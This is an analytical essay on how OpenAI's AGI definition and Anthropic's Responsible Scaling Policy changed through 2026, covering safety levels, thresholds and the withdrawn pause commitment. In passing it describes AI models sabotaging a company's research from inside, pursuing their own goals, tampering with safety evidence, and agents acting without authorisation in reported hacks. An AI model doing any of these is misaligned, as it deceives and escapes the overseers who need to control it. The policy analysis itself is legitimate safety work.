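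Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have instead set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would "define what that means" when the time came. This is like registering the date of a clinical trial's results and choosing its primary outcome afterwards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI" and predicted it could arrive "as early as 2026".

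According to ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*, OpenAI's new statement of principles, published by Altman in April 2026, mentions AGI twice, while the charter mentions it twelve times. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the company as shifting its focus from the future to present-day concerns. That doesn't mean OpenAI has lowered its ambitions. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write about "superintelligence" and the need to limit how capable it becomes relative to people.

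The term "artificial general intelligence" has become harder to use, partly because AI has improved so much. The best models now do expert work in mathematics, programming and computer security. They may already meet OpenAI's 2019 description, which requires expert mastery of more fields than any one person has mastered. Whether they meet the charter's definition depends on how much weight manual work gets, and whether they meet the $100 billion test depends on a forecast of profits. A vague definition mattered little in 2019 because every system clearly failed to meet it, but the choice of definition could now decide whether a system counts as AGI.

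### Whether the definition was worth keeping

People who consider AGI too vague for a contract have good evidence. The companies replaced the definition with a sum of money, then with a panel and finally with fixed dates. Siegler doubted that a panel could define AGI when the companies could not. A court asked to enforce the 2019 wording would have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant, probably after hearing experts from each side. Nobody has found a measure of AGI as simple as the energy ratio that NIF's reviewers used for ignition.

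Critics of the change care more about what OpenAI promised the public. The blogger caput, in *Their principles*, complains that OpenAI has demoted AGI from its guiding aim to a footnote. The old definition at least described what AI could do, and it was public. To invoke the clause, OpenAI would have had to claim openly that its system outperformed people at most valuable work, and outsiders could have examined that claim. Under the April 2026 terms, OpenAI can build such a system without the payments changing or anyone having to announce it.

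The critics are right that something was lost, but the definition was never much of a test. It had no agreed measurements, and until October 2025 only OpenAI's board could decide whether it had been met. Fixed dates are better for dividing revenue, which does not require a theory of intelligence, but they do not help decide when a nonprofit should withhold a powerful system from its investors. For that decision, the companies could have published a list of tasks and a required score, and let the panel start an assessment without waiting for OpenAI.

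### Whether the pledge could still apply

ChatAI notes that the 2026 principles omit the pledge to assist a rival. But in June 2026, two months after publishing them, OpenAI still had the charter on its website with the pledge intact, so it is unclear whether OpenAI considers itself bound by it. If OpenAI has dropped the pledge, leaving the old page online obscures that change.

Someone could argue that Anthropic already meets the charter's typical triggering condition, if it counts as safety-conscious and has a better-than-even chance of building AGI by the end of 2028. OpenAI could reply that it is at least as close to AGI, or that Anthropic does not share its values. The charter has no procedure for settling this, and no one outside OpenAI, including Anthropic, has a stated right to invoke the pledge.

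In practice, the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, would make the decision. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints the directors of the business and can replace them at any time, so it could probably force the company to stop competing. The page doesn't mention the pledge or who would now declare AGI. The rival would also have to accept help.

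Keeping the promise would cost far more than it would have in 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory without outside shareholders. The foundation now owns 26% of the business, and Microsoft, employees and other investors own the rest. OpenAI has also contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and it would need revenue from customers to pay for them.

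## Anthropic's changes to its capability thresholds and security standard

OpenAI never attached a test to its definition of AGI, but Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included sample tasks, pass marks and a timetable for testing. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since, and few of the original numbers remain.

### The AI Safety Levels

Anthropic built its first policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow when they handle dangerous germs. Each level paired a kind of model with the safeguards it needed:

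| Level | Kind of model | Protection against theft | Protection against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Plainly no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to be much use | Stops opportunistic attackers | Usage rules and training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Non-state attackers are unlikely to succeed, and states would face significant expense | Automated detection of misuse and intensive testing by experts |
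| ASL-4 | To be defined before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model | To be defined | To be defined |

A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2.

A model could reach ASL-3 through autonomy alone. Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, such as writing a worm that spreads across undefended computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. Anthropic called these tasks placeholders and expected to replace them.

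Anthropic also promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as extra computing power. The tests were meant to trigger at a sixfold margin below the dangerous level, so a model that narrowly avoided triggering one round could grow fourfold before the next and still be below that level.

### The promise to define the next level

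Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined because it expected any early definition to become outdated. It promised to define the ASL-4 capabilities and the tests for them before it first trained an ASL-3 model, then to define ASL-5 before training an ASL-4 model, and so on. That way, it would always have rules for its next model without having to guess about distant ones.

Anthropic dropped this promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. It explained in the changelog that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups, so defining a whole level at a time would add needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider its full list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The reasoning is sound, since a model could become dangerous in biology long before it could automate research. But the change moves the deadline from before training to when a model already needs stronger safeguards.

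The company did keep part of the promise. Version 2.1 included two thresholds beyond ASL-3, one for weapons and one for AI research. But Anthropic did not specify the ASL-4 safeguards for weapons, which it said it would do in a future update. Less than eight weeks later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic stated in the changelog that it would not maintain the old commitment. In the online log, which more people probably read, it mentioned only the new commitment to reconsider the thresholds.

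Anthropic never published a full ASL-4 standard. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, it wrote that a fixed list of controls for future models was "overly rigid". It still uses the ASL labels for its current safeguards, but for future models it now describes the safety argument a developer should be able to make.

### The lapses of October 2024

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four lapses. Two were the late tests and the replaced autonomy tasks. The other two were that some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step, and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin.

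| Rule in 2023 | Lapse | Rule from October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Test every three months | Staff finished three days late | Test every six months |
| Use the listed autonomy tasks, or amend the policy (on one reading) | Staff used other tasks | No fixed tests, but Anthropic must argue that the model is far enough below the threshold |
| Draw out abilities with methods close to the best available | Some tests lacked basic techniques | Match the effort expected of real attackers |
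| Aim for a sixfold margin | Tests in one area were not designed to establish it | Make informal forecasts of future abilities |

Anthropic made three of these four rules longer or less precise after failing to follow them exactly. In response to the third lapse, it promised to keep track of the gaps in its tests. It judged that all four lapses had posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better ways to track its compliance.

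Some of the flexibility was overdue. Anthropic could not measure the sixfold margin with any confidence, so the margin offered little protection. Fixed tests can also miss new dangers or trigger far too early. The 2023 policy already let Anthropic replace an overcautious test, but only after it had paused training, analysed the risk and amended the policy.

The new approach put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which wrote that it will act as though a model has passed a threshold unless it can show that the model is far enough below it. This is stricter than a test with a pass mark if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer are hard to convince. An outsider could have checked whether a model passed three of five tasks, but will find it harder to check whether those two people were too easily persuaded.

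Version 2.0 also turned the autonomy threshold into a checkpoint. In 2023, a model that reached the threshold needed ASL-3 safeguards. From October 2024, the same ability called only for more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic acknowledged the change in the changelog, explaining that it had set the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and no longer believed that this level of ability needed ASL-3.

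### The insider exclusion of May 2025

The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights. Its main text lists the attackers it covers, including criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and "internal employees". A footnote limits which employees count, and Anthropic rewrote that footnote in version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025:

| | Version 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Version 2.2, 14 May 2025 |
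|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will guard against | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Outside the standard | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Not defined | Has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access |

The new definition classes a thief as "sophisticated" if they can request access to the right system and as a basic risk if they cannot, regardless of skill. The new footnote also excludes anyone working for a foreign state, even if they are unsophisticated.

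Suppose a company has 1,000 employees. Fifty work with the model weights all the time and another 250 can request temporary access. Under the old footnote, the company has to reduce most of the risk from all 1,000, except for the rare highly capable agent of a foreign state. Under the new footnote, it can leave out the 300 who have or can request access, and they are the people best placed to steal the model.

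The definitions also overlap. Anthropic defined a basic insider as someone who does not have access, and a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access or can request temporary access. An employee who could request access but hasn't fits both definitions.

On 22 May, eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated the ASL-3 standard for the first time. It activated the standard because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make weapons.

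#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic called this "a minor revision" in its changelog and gave two reasons for it. The weapons threshold mainly concerns large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats a model's protections) than through theft, so the "relatively small number of employees" who could steal the weights made little difference to the risk. For the first AI research threshold, Anthropic was worried about a model sabotaging the company's work from inside, which a model can do without being stolen.

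The sabotage argument is reasonable, though limited. The jailbreak argument is weaker because it would apply equally to outside hackers, whom the standard still covers. A single thief could also spread a model widely by publishing or selling its weights.

#### Greenblatt's criticism

The day after the activation, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accused Anthropic of quietly lowering the standard at the last minute so that the company could meet it. He doubted that the change was minor, because nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees had the relevant access or what counted as a system that processes weights. If the phrase covers everyone who can work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, it could include a large share of the technical staff.

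Greenblatt also pointed out that criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. A company that isn't protected against its own engineers may therefore not be protected against the criminal hackers that the standard still covers. Employees who care about security can also judge it by asking how they would steal the model. Once the company no longer aims to prevent theft by employees, they have less reason to report that they could steal it.

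He also disputed Anthropic's view of theft. A less careful developer could advance much faster by stealing a model that can do a junior researcher's job. ASL-3 security also has to suffice until a model reaches the next threshold, which is very high for AI research.

Greenblatt's most serious concern was that Anthropic might have broken its own policy before changing it. If its security met the new wording but not the old, it was out of compliance from when it decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 until the new version took effect. He acknowledged that there could be innocent explanations. For instance, Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or made its decision about the model only after 14 May. Version 2.1 allowed Anthropic to use interim measures if it wasn't ready to meet the full standard, but they had to give the same level of assurance.

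#### How quiet the change was

A last-minute change can come from a better understanding of the risk or from self-interest, and outsiders had only eight days to judge which was behind this one. A fixed public comment period before a weaker rule takes effect would have helped.

Anthropic stated in its log which insiders the standard excluded before and after the change, and published a marked-up copy, so the rewording itself was not a quiet redefinition as defined here. Greenblatt himself praised the log and thought most other developers had worse policies. But if Anthropic's security fell short of the old standard, the company should have said so, and that omission would make the change quiet in the most important respect.

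Anthropic could settle most of this by publishing three facts:

- the share of its staff that the new footnote excludes
- the date on which it decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protection
- whether its security on that date met the old wording

### The AI research threshold

Anthropic worries about models that can do AI research because they could speed up the development of even more capable models. It has now described the threshold for this ability in five ways:

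| Version | Date | A model reaches the threshold if |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | it can do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speeds up AI progress |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | the same two abilities, but each is now a separate threshold |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the rate of progress |
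| 3.4 | July 2026 | the same, but progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much |

#### The split of March 2025

Under version 2.0, a model with either ability needed at least ASL-3 security. Anthropic said it also expected to require protection against theft by states, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". Version 2.1 split the threshold in two. A model that could replace the junior researcher, now called AI R&D-4, needed ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. A model that caused dramatic acceleration, AI R&D-5, needed at least ASL-4 security.

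The split made the policy clearer and the requirement for the more dangerous ability firmer. It also removed the expectation that a model at the lower threshold would need more than ASL-3 security. Six weeks later, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security covered.

Anthropic put a number on dramatic acceleration. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024, computing power for the leading models grew 4.2 times a year, better algorithms were worth another factor of 2.8, and improvements after training another 3:

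*4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 times a year*

Two years of such progress in one would be 35², or about 1,200 times, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

#### The judgement on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic originally had a fairly objective way to show that a model was below both thresholds, which was to show that it could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This stops working once models can do such tasks. The company then has to judge whether a model can "fully automate" a junior researcher's work, and the policy included no test or score for that. A model that did nine-tenths of the job might still fall below the threshold, since someone would have to do the rest.

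In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold, but admitted that this judgment was more subjective than it liked. Its policy required it to treat the model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise, so as its evidence weakened, it should have moved closer to treating the model as over the threshold.

In practice, Anthropic partly did so. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable, so that it would not have to rely on the threshold judgement alone. The report on Opus 4.6 covered much of what the written case for AI R&D-4 would have had to cover. The company therefore had little to gain from a lenient judgement, which is a good reason to believe that the judgement was honest, but a weaker reason to believe that it was right.

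Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the junior researcher threshold from its list in version 3.0. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that this version also ended the company's pledge to pause. A separate entry on sabotage now applies to models that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly do lasting damage from inside an AI company. This may well cover models earlier than AI R&D-4 did. Anthropic promises to describe the risks of these models and its monitoring in its regular reports. It expects, but does not guarantee, that it will be able to argue that the models will not carry out such sabotage.

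#### The clarification of April 2026

Version 3.0 kept the idea of two years' progress in one but left out the figure of 1,000. Some readers weren't sure whether the overall rate of AI progress had to double or the productivity of researchers did. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified the overall rate and gave an example. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate means making two such years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

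Doubling what researchers produce has a much smaller effect if computing power doesn't also grow faster. The number of normal years of progress in a year is

*log(combined gain) ÷ log(9)*

which gives these results when computing power keeps growing threefold:

| Case | Gain from algorithms | Combined gain | Normal years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Researchers produce twice as much, and algorithms improve twice as fast | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
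| Researchers produce twice as much, but have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments | 4× (say) | 12× | 1.1 |
| Threshold | 27× | 81× | 2 |

To reach the threshold without extra computing power, researchers would have to fit three years of work on algorithms into one. A company could therefore report truthfully that AI had doubled its researchers' output and still be far below the threshold.

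In its log, Anthropic wrote that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance. It was more candid in the changelog, where it called the revisions "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold. At least two changes were substantive. A model can now also reach the threshold by being able to replace the entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also now compares progress with how fast AI would be improving without significant help from AI, instead of with progress in 2018–2024. Nobody can observe that hypothetical rate, whereas outsiders could estimate the old baseline, although it was crude.

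#### The revision of July 2026

The new comparison soon caused a problem, because progress could meet version 3.1's condition on speed without accelerating. Suppose progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. A ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, so progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. That meets the condition, even though the yearly gain hasn't changed.

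Anthropic excluded such cases in version 3.4. Progress must now also be double the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much, which in this example means an 81-fold gain. If the trend continues, it must also seem "likely" to bring further acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it could. Anthropic said it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and acknowledged that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

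Both changes make the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic openly gave a coherent reason for them. The drawback is that the model in the example stays below the threshold even though AI accounts for half of all progress, which most people would consider a dramatic change in how a laboratory works. The threshold also determines when Anthropic must have an outsider review a heavily redacted risk report, so raising it delays that requirement.

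### The chemical and biological weapons threshold

Anthropic has two weapons thresholds. The lower one concerns people with basic technical training and has changed little since 2024, except that version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from both. The higher one concerns new kinds of weapon and more capable groups. In March 2025 it referred to government programmes with moderate resources. By version 3.0 it covered other groups too, and Anthropic rewrote it again in version 3.3, on 26 May 2026:

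| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | For example, a team with moderate resources and expert support | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes |
| How much help | "significantly help" | Stands in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, from design to use |
| How much harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

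The revision lowers the threshold in one respect and raises it in another. A model that could replace the specialist in a project to make a weapon as deadly as COVID-19 now counts, which it did not before May. But a model that halves the time a team of experts needs to make an even deadlier weapon, without replacing any of them, arguably counted before and no longer does. Measuring whether a model can replace a specialist may be easier than agreeing on what "significantly" means. In its log, Anthropic explained only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern", and mentioned no model that had come close to either version of the threshold.

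The consequences of reaching the threshold have changed more than the threshold itself. In 2025 Anthropic expected a model at this level to need ASL-4 security and misuse protection. Since version 3.0, the company itself has planned to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on how to detect such threats early. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing such a model, but says it cannot commit to doing so alone.

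## Anthropic's withdrawal of its commitment to pause

A capability threshold matters only if something happens when a model reaches it. Anthropic's early policies committed it to stop training or hold back a model if the right safeguards were not ready. It withdrew that commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026, and explained its reasons at length. Nine months later, it delayed its next model, although no rule required it to.

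### The 2023 promise and its exceptions

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models if its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures they required. Under the policy, if a model triggered a warning test before the next level's safeguards were ready, staff would stop training and check whether the model was close to that level. If it was, training would resume only once Anthropic had defined the level and put that level's protections against theft in place. If the model had already passed the level, staff would lock down the weights, and senior executives would meet to decide whether to delete them.

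Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep access to its existing models.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic wrote that its commitment to pause was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy it was adopting "unilaterally". Version 2.2 of the policy, in force until the rewrite, still began by calling it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

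Anthropic could always amend the policy with the board's approval, as long as it published the change before acting on it. Other terms allowed it to relax its safeguards because of what someone else was doing, and these became broader with each major version:

| Version | When Anthropic could go ahead without the full safeguards | What it would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent | Consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible |
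| 2, October 2024 | When another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk | Acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act |
| 3, February 2026 | In most circumstances | Explain its reasoning in regular reports |

In a footnote to the 2023 policy, Anthropic had said that a catastrophic risk in an ordinary competitor's model would not make the same risk acceptable in one of its own. Thirteen months later, it added the competitor clause. Anyone who read version 2 closely could therefore have known that the promise to pause was conditional, but they would have expected a rival to cross the line first and Anthropic to announce that the situation was dangerous.

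### What replaced the promise

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what others do from those it recommends to the whole industry. It said of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company described a collective action problem in which everyone would be safer if all developers held back, but a developer that held back alone would fall behind. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

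The two lists differ most for models that could automate AI research:

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends to every developer |
|---|---|---|
| A government steals or misuses the model | Run ambitious research projects on security and improve its tests for jailbreaks | Make a strong argument that even the most capable states will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
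| Insiders misuse the model | Keep central records of critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour | Have controls that would stop even the chief executive |
| The model pursues dangerous goals of its own | Test Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by studying its inner workings | Make a strong argument that it will not, allowing for the possibility that the model has tampered with the evidence |

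Anthropic could carry out every plan in the middle column without achieving any of the results recommended in the right-hand column, because most of its plans are activities.

An appendix keeps a promise to delay in two situations and adds a weaker promise for a third:

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a model over the AI research threshold, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
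| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety | Yes, until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have models over the threshold. One rival has excellent safeguards and the other has almost none. Anthropic is not in the lead, and not all its competitors are safe, so it has no duty to delay, however dangerous its own model is. One careless company is enough to release Anthropic from the duty, and would also release any other developer that adopted the same terms.

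In April 2026, after readers asked for clearer wording, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix does not cover.

### The Roadmap, the Risk Reports and outside review

Anthropic also took on new duties. It now publishes its nonbinding safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. By April 2026 it had met two of them, launching its security research projects and finishing an internal report on how long it should keep user data to improve its safeguards. Launching a project is an easy goal to meet. A harder goal was to find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who compete for rewards for doing so. Anthropic set this goal in February, with "moderate confidence" of meeting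 it by 1 January 2027.

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of reward schemes for its biological weapons filters. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had published the measure and the date in advance. This is some evidence that a company can take a goal seriously without committing to stop work if it misses the goal.

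Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and the riskiest models it uses internally. It must admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it goes ahead partly because others would create similar risks anyway, it must compare itself with those competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve such a report. These requirements preserve much of what version 2 required Anthropic to disclose if it used the competitor clause.

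Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a model over the AI research threshold and the company has redacted the public version so heavily that readers cannot judge the risk. The reviewer sees a nearly complete copy and publishes comments. In April 2026 Anthropic strengthened this arrangement by letting the Trust request a review of any report and requiring the Trust to approve the reviewer. The Trust can also request a private review. In July the company reduced internal access to the full report, which must now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance.

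### How open the change was

The rewrite redefined Anthropic's duty to delay, which used to depend mainly on its own models and safeguards and now depends mainly on competitors. Anthropic also changed how it chooses safeguards. It used to start from what would make the risk acceptable, but the goals in its Roadmap have to be "ambitious, yet achievable".

Overall, Anthropic made this revision openly. It published the new policy with a long post about which parts of its original plan had failed, and also described there an easier option that it had rejected. It had never fully defined the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards, so it could have defined them so that they were easy to meet. The promise to pause would then have stayed in the policy but required almost nothing, and few outsiders would have noticed.

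Someone who read only the post could have missed what had been removed, because the word "pause" does not appear in it. Anthropic had itemised the changes in some earlier versions, but its changelog entry for version 3.0 just calls it a comprehensive rewrite and links to the post. The log also has no marked-up copy of this version. A list of the dropped duties would have been short and useful, even if a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might have been unreadable. GovAI noticed, for example, that references to cyber operations had disappeared without explanation. Anthropic also wrote that its previous policy had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which leaves out the competitor clause in version 2.

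In a personal essay published the same day, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the biggest change in the new version was the retreat from promises to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic made the change before it had found that any model had crossed an upper threshold. This gave outsiders far more time to object than the eight days they had in May 2025, when the company narrowed its security standard. But Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders already saw a reasonable chance of crossing the upper thresholds within two years.

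### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of these policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for a rewrite the following month.

Karnofsky's argument starts with a success, the ASL-3 standard, which required Anthropic to make its models resist jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons. Researchers built classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' questions and Claude's answers. Many other teams then had to help, for instance by fitting the classifiers into products and dealing with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. Karnofsky believes the company would not have managed this without the policy, which acted as a "forcing function" for busy people with other priorities. He thinks it worked mainly because leaders had publicly backed a difficult but possible goal, and much less because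 of the threat of a pause.

Security went less well. Some staff thought ASL-3 required stopping skilled colleagues with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought it required something easier. The ASL-4 goals were so far out of reach that staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope the thresholds were far away.

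METR had suggested in 2023 that a company could carry on if competitors refused to stop, provided it told governments there was an immediate danger. Karnofsky now thinks this overlooked a large gap between failing to show that a risk is low and showing that it is high. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after efforts that included a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Such trials are also slow, and Anthropic says more powerful models are available by the time one ends.

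A company in this position can reasonably add a filter as a precaution. Stopping work is much harder to justify, because the company would give up a great deal based on evidence that might not persuade anyone else to stop.

Karnofsky also argues that the threat of a pause distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. The company's policy would have required it to slow down or stop if it had declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

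This insider's admission is valuable, and it also helps his critics by giving outsiders a reason to doubt close judgments such as the one on Claude Opus 4.6. It only partly supports dropping the commitment to pause, because Anthropic could have reduced the same pressure by letting someone else make the decision.

Karnofsky's last argument is against pausing alone. Many people understood the upper thresholds to require protection against government hackers. He saw no way to achieve this in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or doing something equally drastic. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which describes the highest of its own security levels as "currently not possible". Karnofsky expected some competitors to treat a pause as an opportunity, and policymakers to dismiss the company as alarmist. He compares the situation to a race in which the leader is the most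 credible person to propose a draw.

Anthropic repeated much of this in June 2026. According to Quartz (2026), it argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who was in front. It said a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in different countries to stop on the same terms and be able to check on one another, and that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

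### The critics' case and the replies

Many of the critics agreed that Anthropic had to drop the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought it was unworkable and that the company was right to abandon it. He objected to how Anthropic had used the promise while it was in force. Mowshowitz collects the evidence for this objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

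In one exchange, someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". Habryka reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

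People relied on these assurances. Ruben Bloom, another critic, recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 to worry less because the company would not push AI capabilities forward. After Anthropic built some of the leading models, he heard that the scaling policy was the reason to worry less. Habryka argues that staff benefited because others stopped criticising them for working there. Like Tesla's early customers, people who supported Anthropic for this reason had acted on a claim about the future, but they had no contract to enforce in court.

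The critics also argue that a pause commitment is needed only when a company would otherwise prefer to continue. If the company can cancel the commitment as that moment approaches, it is bound only when it would have paused anyway. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could not cancel at will, since the rewrite took about a year of hard work. That is a real obstacle, but a company that expects a pause to set it back by months will usually find the time to do that work.

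Hubinger responded that he had meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that they would never change. This is a fair reading of his exchange with the critic, but it doesn't explain the private assurances that Habryka describes. Karnofsky pointed out that the policy had always allowed for revision and had a competitor clause. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, wrote that the company had misjudged how much policy and coordination there would be by 2026. He thought the new commitments still had some force because outsiders would be able to verify more.

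Anthropic could have kept the old policy until it needed the competitor clause. Karnofsky rejected this because he thought the policy was distorting the company's work every day. He also thought a last-minute change would show other developers that they could drop their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Mowshowitz, who believes that Anthropic broke important promises, agreed that it was better to say so in advance.

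GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive. They still think that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a strong public signal of danger, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies the release would get less attention. They worried less about this than others did because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. In their view, it had three options:

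1. It could keep the promise and fall behind.
2. It could keep the promise and use the competitor clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding.
3. It could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures.

They preferred the third option, although they thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for releasing very capable models. A fourth option was to replace the open-ended pause with a short, fixed one that Anthropic could manage, in keeping with Karnofsky's view that goals should be difficult but achievable.

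### The delay of November 2026

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic did stop training unreleased models for several weeks that year, after two incidents in which its models acted without authorisation. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The announcement was in an amendment to its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors before it sells shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amendment, in which Anthropic based the finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, released the day before, to have crossed the threshold,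 though it called this assessment uncertain.

Under version 2.2, a model that crossed the nearest equivalent threshold would have needed at least ASL-4 security. If that security was not ready, Anthropic would have had to pause unless it used the competitor clause. The promise could therefore have constrained Anthropic less than nine months after the company dropped it. The announcement also gives Karnofsky's argument some support, since Anthropic declared the threshold met before any existing model had clearly crossed it, which may be easier to do when the declaration no longer stops the company's work. But investors can sue over important omissions from a prospectus, so Anthropic had another reason to be candid.

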